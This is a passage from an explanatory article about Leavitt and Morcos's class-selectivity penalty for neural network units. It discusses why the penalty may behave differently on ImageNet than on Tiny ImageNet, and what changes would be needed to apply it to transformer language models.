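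The penalty may also measure something different on ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index on each training batch. If the ImageNet study did the same with its batches of 256 pictures, each batch would contain only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, usually with one picture each. A class average would often be the response to a single picture, so the penalty would discourage units from responding strongly to any one picture, whatever its class. Leavitt and Morcos say that using the penalty with large numbers of classes is an open problem.

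The penalty made little difference on ImageNet at α = −1, the value that gave the best accuracy for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, since the ImageNet one left out the last group of layers and ran for only 20 epochs.

### Applying the method to transformers

All of these experiments used convolutional networks that classify images. Leavitt and Morcos warn that the results might not hold for other tasks, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* makes the same point about language.

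The method would also need changes for many transformers, because the index assumes that activations are never negative and their GELU units can have negative activations. Leavitt and Morcos had the same problem with their modified ReLU and solved it by subtracting the lowest activation before calculating the index. Language models also predict the next token and have no short list of classes. Researchers would first have to choose the classes, such as languages or topics, and the experiment would then test whether the model needs units selective for those particular classes.
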